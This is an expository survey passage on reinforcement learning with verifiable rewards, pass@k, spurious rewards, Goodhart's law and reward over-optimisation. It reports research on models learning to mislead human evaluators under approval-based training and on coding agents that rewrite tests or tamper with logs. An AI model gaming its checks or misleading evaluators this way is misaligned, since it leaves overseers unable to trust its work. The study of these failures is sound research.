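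The largest gains need careful interpretation, because part of a gain over a base model may come from learning to format answers so that the grader can extract them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.82 to 75.85 per cent on MATH-500. The starting score is probably a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. Yue and colleagues observe that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples. A grader that can't extract an answer marks it wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

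### Correctness and approval as rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared training on a task metric with training on human approval, using two tasks whose answers a program can check. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote code for problems from the APPS benchmark, which have 34 unit tests each on average. The starting models were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, after some imitation training.

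The main experiment used rewards meant to resemble human judgment. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

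Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, which they could run on tests of their own. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, while approval and the evaluators' mistakes both went up:

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
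|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' error rate was 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

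Wen and colleagues also trained the models on an oracle reward, which was 1 for choosing the right answer or passing every APPS test and 0 otherwise. This time correctness rose. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved increased far less than under the human-style rewards. On programs, the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. On questions, they found the model's arguments unconvincing and tended to answer that they were unsure. The reward for questions depended only on which answer the model chose, so it did not train the model to explain that answer better.

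Correctness was both the reward and the measure, so its rise is unsurprising, and Wen and colleagues treat it mainly as a sign that their training code worked. The evaluators' behaviour is more informative, although it comes from a subset of 160 questions and from models that were small even for 2024. In the programming half of the experiment, both rewards were test suites, one with two easy tests and the other with about 34, so it doesn't really compare people with a metric. The programs that misled the evaluators came from training on the weaker suite. The result therefore favours rewards that cover more of the goal, and is weaker evidence for preferring automated checks to human judgment.

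### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

Accuracy can rise because a model learns to solve problems that were beyond it, or because it becomes more reliable on problems that it already solved now and then. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it they draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ samples contains at least one of them. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the usual formula, which researchers then average over the problems in a benchmark:

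$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 10 sampled programs are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct program, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30 per cent of its attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

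| Attempts ($k$) | Base model, first problem | Base model, second problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

At one attempt the trained model looks almost three times as good, yet with ten attempts the base model is already ahead.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in real models. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and much of the later debate is a response to it. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained on checkable mathematics answers. The trained versions scored higher at $k = 1$, but as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of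 science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In the training run that raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, pass@256 fell throughout. The pattern was similar for programming and mathematics with images, where the starting models had already been instruction-trained.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition, the trained model could solve almost no problems that the base model could not. Base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which its developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Its whole pass@k curve lay above that of its base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct solutions easier to sample but that the base model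 limits what the trained model can solve.

An obvious objection is that, with enough attempts, a base model will get some answers right by luck. This is a serious concern for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on hard problems. The base model reached the correct final answer on 25 hard GSM8K problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid working. On AIME, the same was true for 5 of 6 problems, after they set aside one ambiguous case. This is reassuring for school-level problems, but six problems are too few to settle the question for competition ones. The programming results are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by chance.

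Reduced output variety explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues sampled from the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's variety, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's rare solutions. Switching between six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, made little difference.

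*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. With groups of eight samples, a problem with a 1 per cent success rate yields no correct sample in 92 per cent of groups, so the reward usually can't reinforce its rare solutions. Updates for other problems still change the same weights. In a controlled study with 3,000 prompts, ordinary GRPO made the model lose the ability to solve such problems. A variant that held the policy close to the base model on the risky prompts, and trained normally on the rest, preserved that ability. This suggests why a KL penalty spread evenly over all prompts might not help, although the paper presents its method only as a proof of concept.

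### Larger runs, teachers and tools

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model and found that, early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The paper interprets this as a phase in which training expands what the model can solve, followed by one in which it only sharpens existing abilities. The initial rise is a counterexample to the claim that pass@k at large $k$ can only fall.

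Whether the first phase adds new ability is less clear. A problem that a base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@1024 of about 10 per cent, so most evaluations would count it as unsolvable. If training raises the success rate to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises to 64 per cent. The chart would appear to show new ability, though the training did the same thing as in the second phase, only to rarer solutions. *Ring-Zero* itself describes the new patterns as dormant since pretraining. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so any fixed $k$ sets a somewhat arbitrary line between "very unlikely" and "impossible". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large $k$, even random typing would produce a correct solution.

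*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses problems on which every attempt fails, so that the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. It uses pass@k to find problems just out of reach, gives the model a little guidance from a teacher until some attempts earn a reward, and then continues with reinforcement learning. Over successive rounds, fewer problems remained out of reach. The method raises the limit on what the model can solve, but it does so with information from the teacher that the reward alone did not supply, which fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

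The limit also depends on what the model is allowed to do while it works. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to models that use tools by adding a second number for the rounds of interaction allowed. On questions that required a comparison, an untrained base model's pass@64 rose from 6 per cent with no interaction to 84 per cent with a single round, with no change to its weights. A ceiling measured on single written answers may therefore not hold for agents, and Yue and colleagues list the lack of multi-turn interaction among the limitations of their experiments.

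The dispute matters most for forecasts, because a method that only makes existing solutions more frequent will stop producing gains sooner than one that finds new ones. It matters less to most users. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer benefits from a rise from 26 to 42 per cent, whatever caused it. Someone with a reliable grader and the budget for 256 attempts may be better off with the base model.

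### Gains from a random reward

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, then perhaps the reward doesn't have to be right. Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct answers with worse and worse signals and keeping everything else the same. In one run the reward depended on a coin toss. In another, they took problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that wrong answer. The gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percentage points, were:

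| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

A reward with no information about correctness produced nearly three quarters of the gain on MATH-500. A rise of 21 points on this model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

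A coin-toss reward pushes every kind of output up and down equally often, yet the model still moves in a consistent direction. In their revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping in GRPO, which favours behaviour that is already common. With the clipping limit of one fifth from the earlier example, upward pushes on a token with probability 0.05 stop at 0.06. Upward pushes on a token at 0.9 never reach the limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but downward pushes stop at 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to make a likely token more likely.

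In Qwen2.5-Math, one such common behaviour is to write Python code in the middle of a solution, although the model has no means of running it. Before training, about 65 per cent of its answers on MATH-500 contained code, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90 per cent. This increase can't explain the whole gain, however. The figures imply a starting accuracy of about 49 per cent, so even if every answer had contained code and 60.9 per cent had been right, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from the coin toss. Shao and colleagues present the code habit as a case study and don't claim that it explains everything.

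Other researchers explain the effect differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over different outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, and found that the outcome depended on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens. The paper suggests that the prompt elicits useful behaviour, which some random updates then happen to reinforce.

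The results depend heavily on the starting model. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models but did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward was the correct answer, which is good evidence that correct rewards do teach something. Two published methods that needed almost no correct answers likewise worked well on Qwen models and often failed on others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* complicates this division by model family, since it found the same influence of the prompt in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

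### Contaminated test problems

The odd results on Qwen models may also be due to contamination, meaning that benchmark problems, or close copies, were in the data the models first learned from. Later training could then raise scores by helping the models recall answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that Alibaba's own technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and test portions of the MATH dataset are so similar.

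AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because its problems are newer than the training data of all the models that Shao and colleagues used. Rewards other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding the correct answer did clearly better. Contamination would explain this pattern, but the 2025 problems may also just be harder for the model, and in a set of 30 problems, 4.5 points is between one and two problems. Contamination may well inflate the gains on MATH-500, but it is unclear how much of the coin-toss effect it explains.

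### Controls for a claimed gain

The coin-toss reward is a good control for testing a new reward. A developer can train the same model for the same number of steps on random rewards, and count only the difference between the two gains as the new reward's contribution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that difference is 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain. The test should also include at least one model from another family, as Shao and colleagues recommend, and some problems that are newer than the models.

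Unequal sampling budgets can make comparisons misleading even on uncontaminated problems. In the earlier best-of-n example, eight attempts instead of one raised the chance of a pass from 25 to 90 per cent without any training. If a paper compares its trained model's best of eight with somebody else's single-attempt figure for the base model, most of the "gain" is just extra sampling. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reran representative comparisons with equal budgets to isolate this effect and the effects of changes in prompt template, judge and dataset version. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts and the same length limit. The base model should also get a prompt that suits it, because otherwise the measured gain includes improvements that come only from repairing the format. Reporting pass@k for several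 values of $k$ adds little work and shows whether the curves cross.

The same paper warns of what it calls attempt inflation, in which the trained model answers questions it would have declined before training. Suppose a model used to decline 20 questions in a hundred and now guesses at all of them, getting 4 right. Its accuracy rises by 4 points, but users also receive 16 more wrong answers. A grader that gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" encourages this guessing. The remedy is to report wrong answers and refusals separately, and to include a comparison model trained by imitation on the same data, so that readers can see which drawbacks come from the reinforcement learning.

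Finally, the gain should show up in a held-out score, and Zhang's experiment is a good example of how to check this. He registered the analysis before collecting the data and trained two copies of each model on the same tasks, with the same compute and the same five random seeds. The reward for one copy came from a programming benchmark's original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and the reward for the other came from a much larger set of tests. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the two copies' scores differed by 0.20 points on held-out tasks, where both were scored with the larger set.

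## Why pushing a score harder can lower quality

The inflated training reward in Zhang's experiment did the model little measurable harm. In other runs, the outputs got worse while the score kept climbing. Whether quality declines depends on which outputs the metric overrates, by how much, and how easily the model can learn to produce them. The presence of errors alone can't explain the difference between runs, because every practical metric makes errors.

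### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a metric can break the metric's connection with the goal. The paper discusses any "regulator" who acts on a metric, but each variant has a counterpart in language models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the metric. Suppose a developer samples a hundred translations of a sentence and keeps the one that a learned quality metric scores highest. That translation is probably better than average, but the metric probably also happened to overrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

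In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the outputs into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose a reward model learned from answers of 50 to 300 words, among which the longer ones were better. A policy trained against it may keep lengthening its answers far beyond 300 words, where extra length no longer helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and report having seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

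Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long because information takes words, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Optimizing for length can therefore fail even at ordinary lengths, without any extrapolation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example, a teacher raises test scores by altering the marks.

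Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and responds to the metric. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect it. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its program passes is a close parallel, and Wang and colleagues list test rewriting among the typical exploits of agents that use tools. Altering a metric is a causal failure if the person relying on it does the altering, as with the teacher's marks, and an adversarial failure if somebody else does it in response to an incentive. Whether a trained policy counts as "somebody else" is debatable, and the four variants often occur together.

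### Why noise alone doesn't cause a decline

In the regressional case, let $V$ be an output's value on the goal and $E$ the metric's error, so that the score is $U = V + E$. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because $V$ and $E$ contribute equally to the score's variance, each makes up half of that expected score, and the output's expected value on the goal is about 1.77.

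A developer who took the score at face value would be disappointed by half. Still, 1.77 is much better than the 0 of an average output, and with 1,000 draws the goal rises further, to 2.29, while the score reaches 4.58. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal errors: the goal receives the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

of any gain in the score. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the goal, a tenth of each gain is real. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) accordingly describes normally distributed errors as giving only a very weak form of the law.

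For the regressional case, *Embedded Agency* suggests to "just use Bayes". Someone who knows the two variances can halve each score to get a calibrated estimate. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the same output is still chosen. The correction improves the choice only if the metric is noisier for some outputs than for others.

### A rare exploit that takes over

For the goal to fall, the metric has to prefer something bad to something good. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for passing the tests and a bonus of 0.2 for finishing almost instantly. A correct program passes but is too slow for the bonus. The stored-answer program computes nothing, so it gets both. For simplicity, let the model write only three outputs:

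| Output | Probability in the reference model | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.699 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0 |

This metric looks excellent by the usual checks. Its correlation with the goal is 0.997 across the reference model's outputs, and a person who reads 100 samples has a 90 per cent chance of not seeing the exploit.

The optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. The results are exact:

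| $\beta$ | Correct | Exploit | Average metric | Average goal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 97.6% | 0.9% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 0.025 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 1.18 | 0.09 | 6.1 |

At $\beta = 0.2$, training has done what the developer hoped for. By $\beta = 0.025$, the policy is much worse than the reference model, even though the metric has risen throughout. The exploit's score advantage of 0.2 multiplies its probability relative to correct programs by only 2.7 at $\beta = 0.2$, but by almost 3,000 at $\beta = 0.025$. That is more than enough to overcome a starting ratio of 300 to 1 in favor of correct programs.

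As $1/\beta$ increases, the log-probability of each output changes at a rate equal to its score minus the policy's current average score. Correct programs score 1, so they become more common while the average is below 1. The average reaches 1 at $\beta \approx 0.15$, where the goal peaks at 0.985. Increasing $1/\beta$ further makes correct programs rarer, because they then score below average.

The same calculation works for any number of outputs. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, $g$ for the goal and $r$ for the metric,

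$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g, r).$$

Optimising the metric raises the goal as long as the two are positively correlated across the policy's current outputs. In the example, most of the early variation is between correct and wrong programs, which the metric separates perfectly. Optimisation removes the wrong programs, leaving correct ones and exploits, and the metric scores the exploits higher. A validation study on the reference model's outputs can't detect this reversal, however high the correlation it finds, unless it samples enough exploits to matter.

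### How Gao and colleagues measured it

Researchers had often seen a proxy rise while quality fell, but measuring the effect with people was expensive because tracing a curve takes a great many human comparisons. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked how the policy's score from the gold model changed.

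They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n, the bound given earlier is the exact divergence if no two samples ever get the same score. An output that scores higher than a fraction $v$ of what the reference model writes is then $n v^{n-1}$ times as likely to win a contest among $n$ samples as to come up in a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

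$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\!\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives a divergence of 3.6 for the best of 100, whatever the metric. For language models it is only an upper bound, because their outputs are discrete and some have appreciable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses this case. In the three-output example, the true divergence for the best of 1,000 is 4.2, against a bound of 5.9.

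The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. With $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted to each set-up, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this curve can't be right for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000.

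Proxies that were larger or had more training data allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

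Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using the four variants of Goodhart's law. They attribute the decline in the goal, and so most of $b$, to extremal Goodhart, because noise alone can't make the goal fall, and they attribute the shortfall in $a$ to regressional Goodhart. This interpretation is based on the fitted curves, and they ran no experiment to separate the variants.

The gold model is the main weakness of the design. It is a reward model much like the proxies, so its errors may resemble theirs more than a person's would. The experiment also can't measure anything that people want but the gold model doesn't capture.

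### The same pattern in DPO

Two years after Gao and colleagues' study, Rafailov and colleagues found the same problem in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, with seven values of the KL coefficient. The held-out score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

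As the policies moved further from the reference model, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so neither of Gao's formulas is clearly better supported.

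The decline also did not show up in the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, summary quality had no clear relation to the training loss or to how accurately the policy's implied reward ranked preference pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how much of the policy's behaviour the training pairs leave undetermined. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and that the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. If the reference model makes these two responses equally likely, any policy that also makes them equally likely minimises the DPO loss. That includes a policy that writes each of them half the time, but also one that almost always writes the third, about which the data contain no information. Real preference data cover a vanishingly small share of the possible responses,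 so many such solutions are possible. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, the trained policies gave substantial probability to responses outside the data. This explanation differs from the usual account of over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits a mistaken reward.

GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for what readers want. But they are independent of the training loss, so the fall in the win rate is evidence that quality declined, although the verdicts may reflect declines that readers wouldn't notice or miss ones that they would.

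### Curves that don't rise and fall

Both experiments are now dated, since their policies were small and wrote only text. Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became strong enough to manipulate the proxy. The April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers agents that tamper with tests and logs, and nobody has shown that the curves apply to such agents.

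Later researchers also questioned whether quality normally rises and then falls as a score is pushed harder. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied selection among sampled outputs and found conditions under which quality improves steadily, rises and then falls, declines immediately, or declines and then improves. An imperfect proxy does not by itself determine which of these occurs.

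Wahi's example of steady improvement is a proxy equal to the goal plus a constant. A grader that adds 10 points to every answer is badly miscalibrated, but it ranks the answers correctly, so the answer it scores highest out of $n$ is the best one. Under the KL-regularised objective, the constant cancels, and the optimal policy is the same as training on the goal would give. The covariance formula shows that pushing the score harder also never lowers average quality for any other metric that ranks outputs in the same order as the goal, even if its scale is distorted, because a quantity never has a negative covariance with an increasing function of itself.

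Wahi computes exactly how optimising against two proxies changes the average goal value of a model with five possible outputs, which starts at 0.31. The first proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n against it raises the goal value to 0.68, but as $n$ grows further, the rare outputs turn up more often and the value falls towards 0.10. The second proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so the goal value falls from the start.

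### When two rewards can't be gamed against each other

A developer might want a guarantee that a decline is impossible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a guarantee exists. They define a proxy and a goal as hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two rank in opposite ways:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi'),$$

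where $J$ is the average reward of a policy. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never lower the goal, whatever route the training takes.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than a set the owner values more. If it counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if their combined value is less than that of any room left in.

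The robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms. Language models choose at random, and for random policies the result is much harsher. Take a pass-or-fail test and a goal that gives half credit to a nearly correct program:

| Output | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly correct | 0 | 0.5 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

The metric never ranks a worse program above a better one. A model that always writes the nearly correct program scores 0 on the metric and 0.5 on the goal. A model that writes the correct program 10 per cent of the time and the useless one otherwise scores 0.1 on both. The second model scores higher on the metric although it is much worse on the goal, so the metric and goal form a hackable pair.

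Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a goal unhackable if raising the proxy can never lower the goal. They prove that, over the set of all random policies, this holds only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Average rewards are linear in the probabilities, so if two rewards trade outputs off at different rates, some change in the mixture of outputs raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model, there is always some safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developer's own metric is one.

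They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", but they also call their definition arguably too strict, and a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. In the half-credit example, the metric and the goal are hackable, yet their covariance is never negative along the path of KL-regularised optimal policies, so the goal never falls. The metric and the goal rank two policies in opposite orders, but this kind of optimisation wouldn't move from one to the other.

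Later definitions are closer to what people mean by the term. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the goal under the reference policy and counts it as reward hacking when optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the goal worse than at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the condition as

$$J_{\text{goal}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

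where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that does best on the proxy. The three-output metric meets this condition despite its correlation of 0.997, because the best policy by that metric always writes the exploit. The half-credit metric does not, since its best policy always writes the correct program. A developer who applied the same comparison during training would notice the problem late, though. At $\beta = 0.05$ the goal has already fallen from 0.98 to 0.85, but it is still far above the reference model's 0.30.

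### What distance from the reference model can tell

Although quality fell as the KL divergence grew in these experiments, the divergence alone does not determine a policy's quality. In the three-output example, a policy that always writes the correct program has a KL divergence of about 1.2. So does a policy that writes the exploit 26 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The goal is 1 for the first policy and 0.22 for the second.

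A policy that has moved further from its starting point can exploit the proxy less than one that has hardly moved. Wahi constructs a case in which a policy at a divergence of 0.28 has shifted probability away from an output that the proxy overrates, while a policy at 0.013 has shifted probability towards it. The gap between proxy and goal is larger for the second policy.

Gao and colleagues found the same limitation in practice. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or decline. They concluded that KL divergence works for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

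What a limit on the divergence does provide is a ceiling. If the metric's error always lies within a range of width $M$, then, as Wahi derives from a standard inequality, the average error can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

In the three-output example, $M$ is 1.2. At $\beta = 0.2$ the ceiling is 0.89, but the average error has changed by only about 0.01, so the guarantee is valid but very loose. It also limits only the disagreement between metric and goal, so a policy can satisfy it while the goal falls.

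### Very large errors

That ceiling also requires the error to have a limited range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what a KL penalty achieves when it doesn't. They again write the score as the goal plus an error. Everything then turns on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

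$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a $1/x^2$ chance of exceeding $x$. Under the reference model, one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a hundred, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises its average score by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it still gains at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.00015.

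This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, a gain of 10 points from errors above 1,000 requires a divergence of 9.9, and using still larger errors doesn't reduce that divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high score and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy is almost identical to the reference model, so if the goal is light-tailed, the policy gains practically nothing on it. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is more a wasted training run than a harmful one. A KL penalty can't prevent it, because there is almost no divergence to penalise.

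If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the goal, the optimal policy's goal value increases without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided that the goal has no upper bound. The error's tail also matters when a developer simply keeps outputs above a score threshold and the error is independent of the goal. Raising the threshold keeps improving the goal if the error is light-tailed, but if the tail is heavy enough, the outputs that pass end up no better than average, because a very high score then usually comes from a very large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

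Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards but found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence one time in a hundred would have gained about 0.03 in average reward for a divergence of 13.35. These results are encouraging for reward models of that generation, but they cover only two models, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

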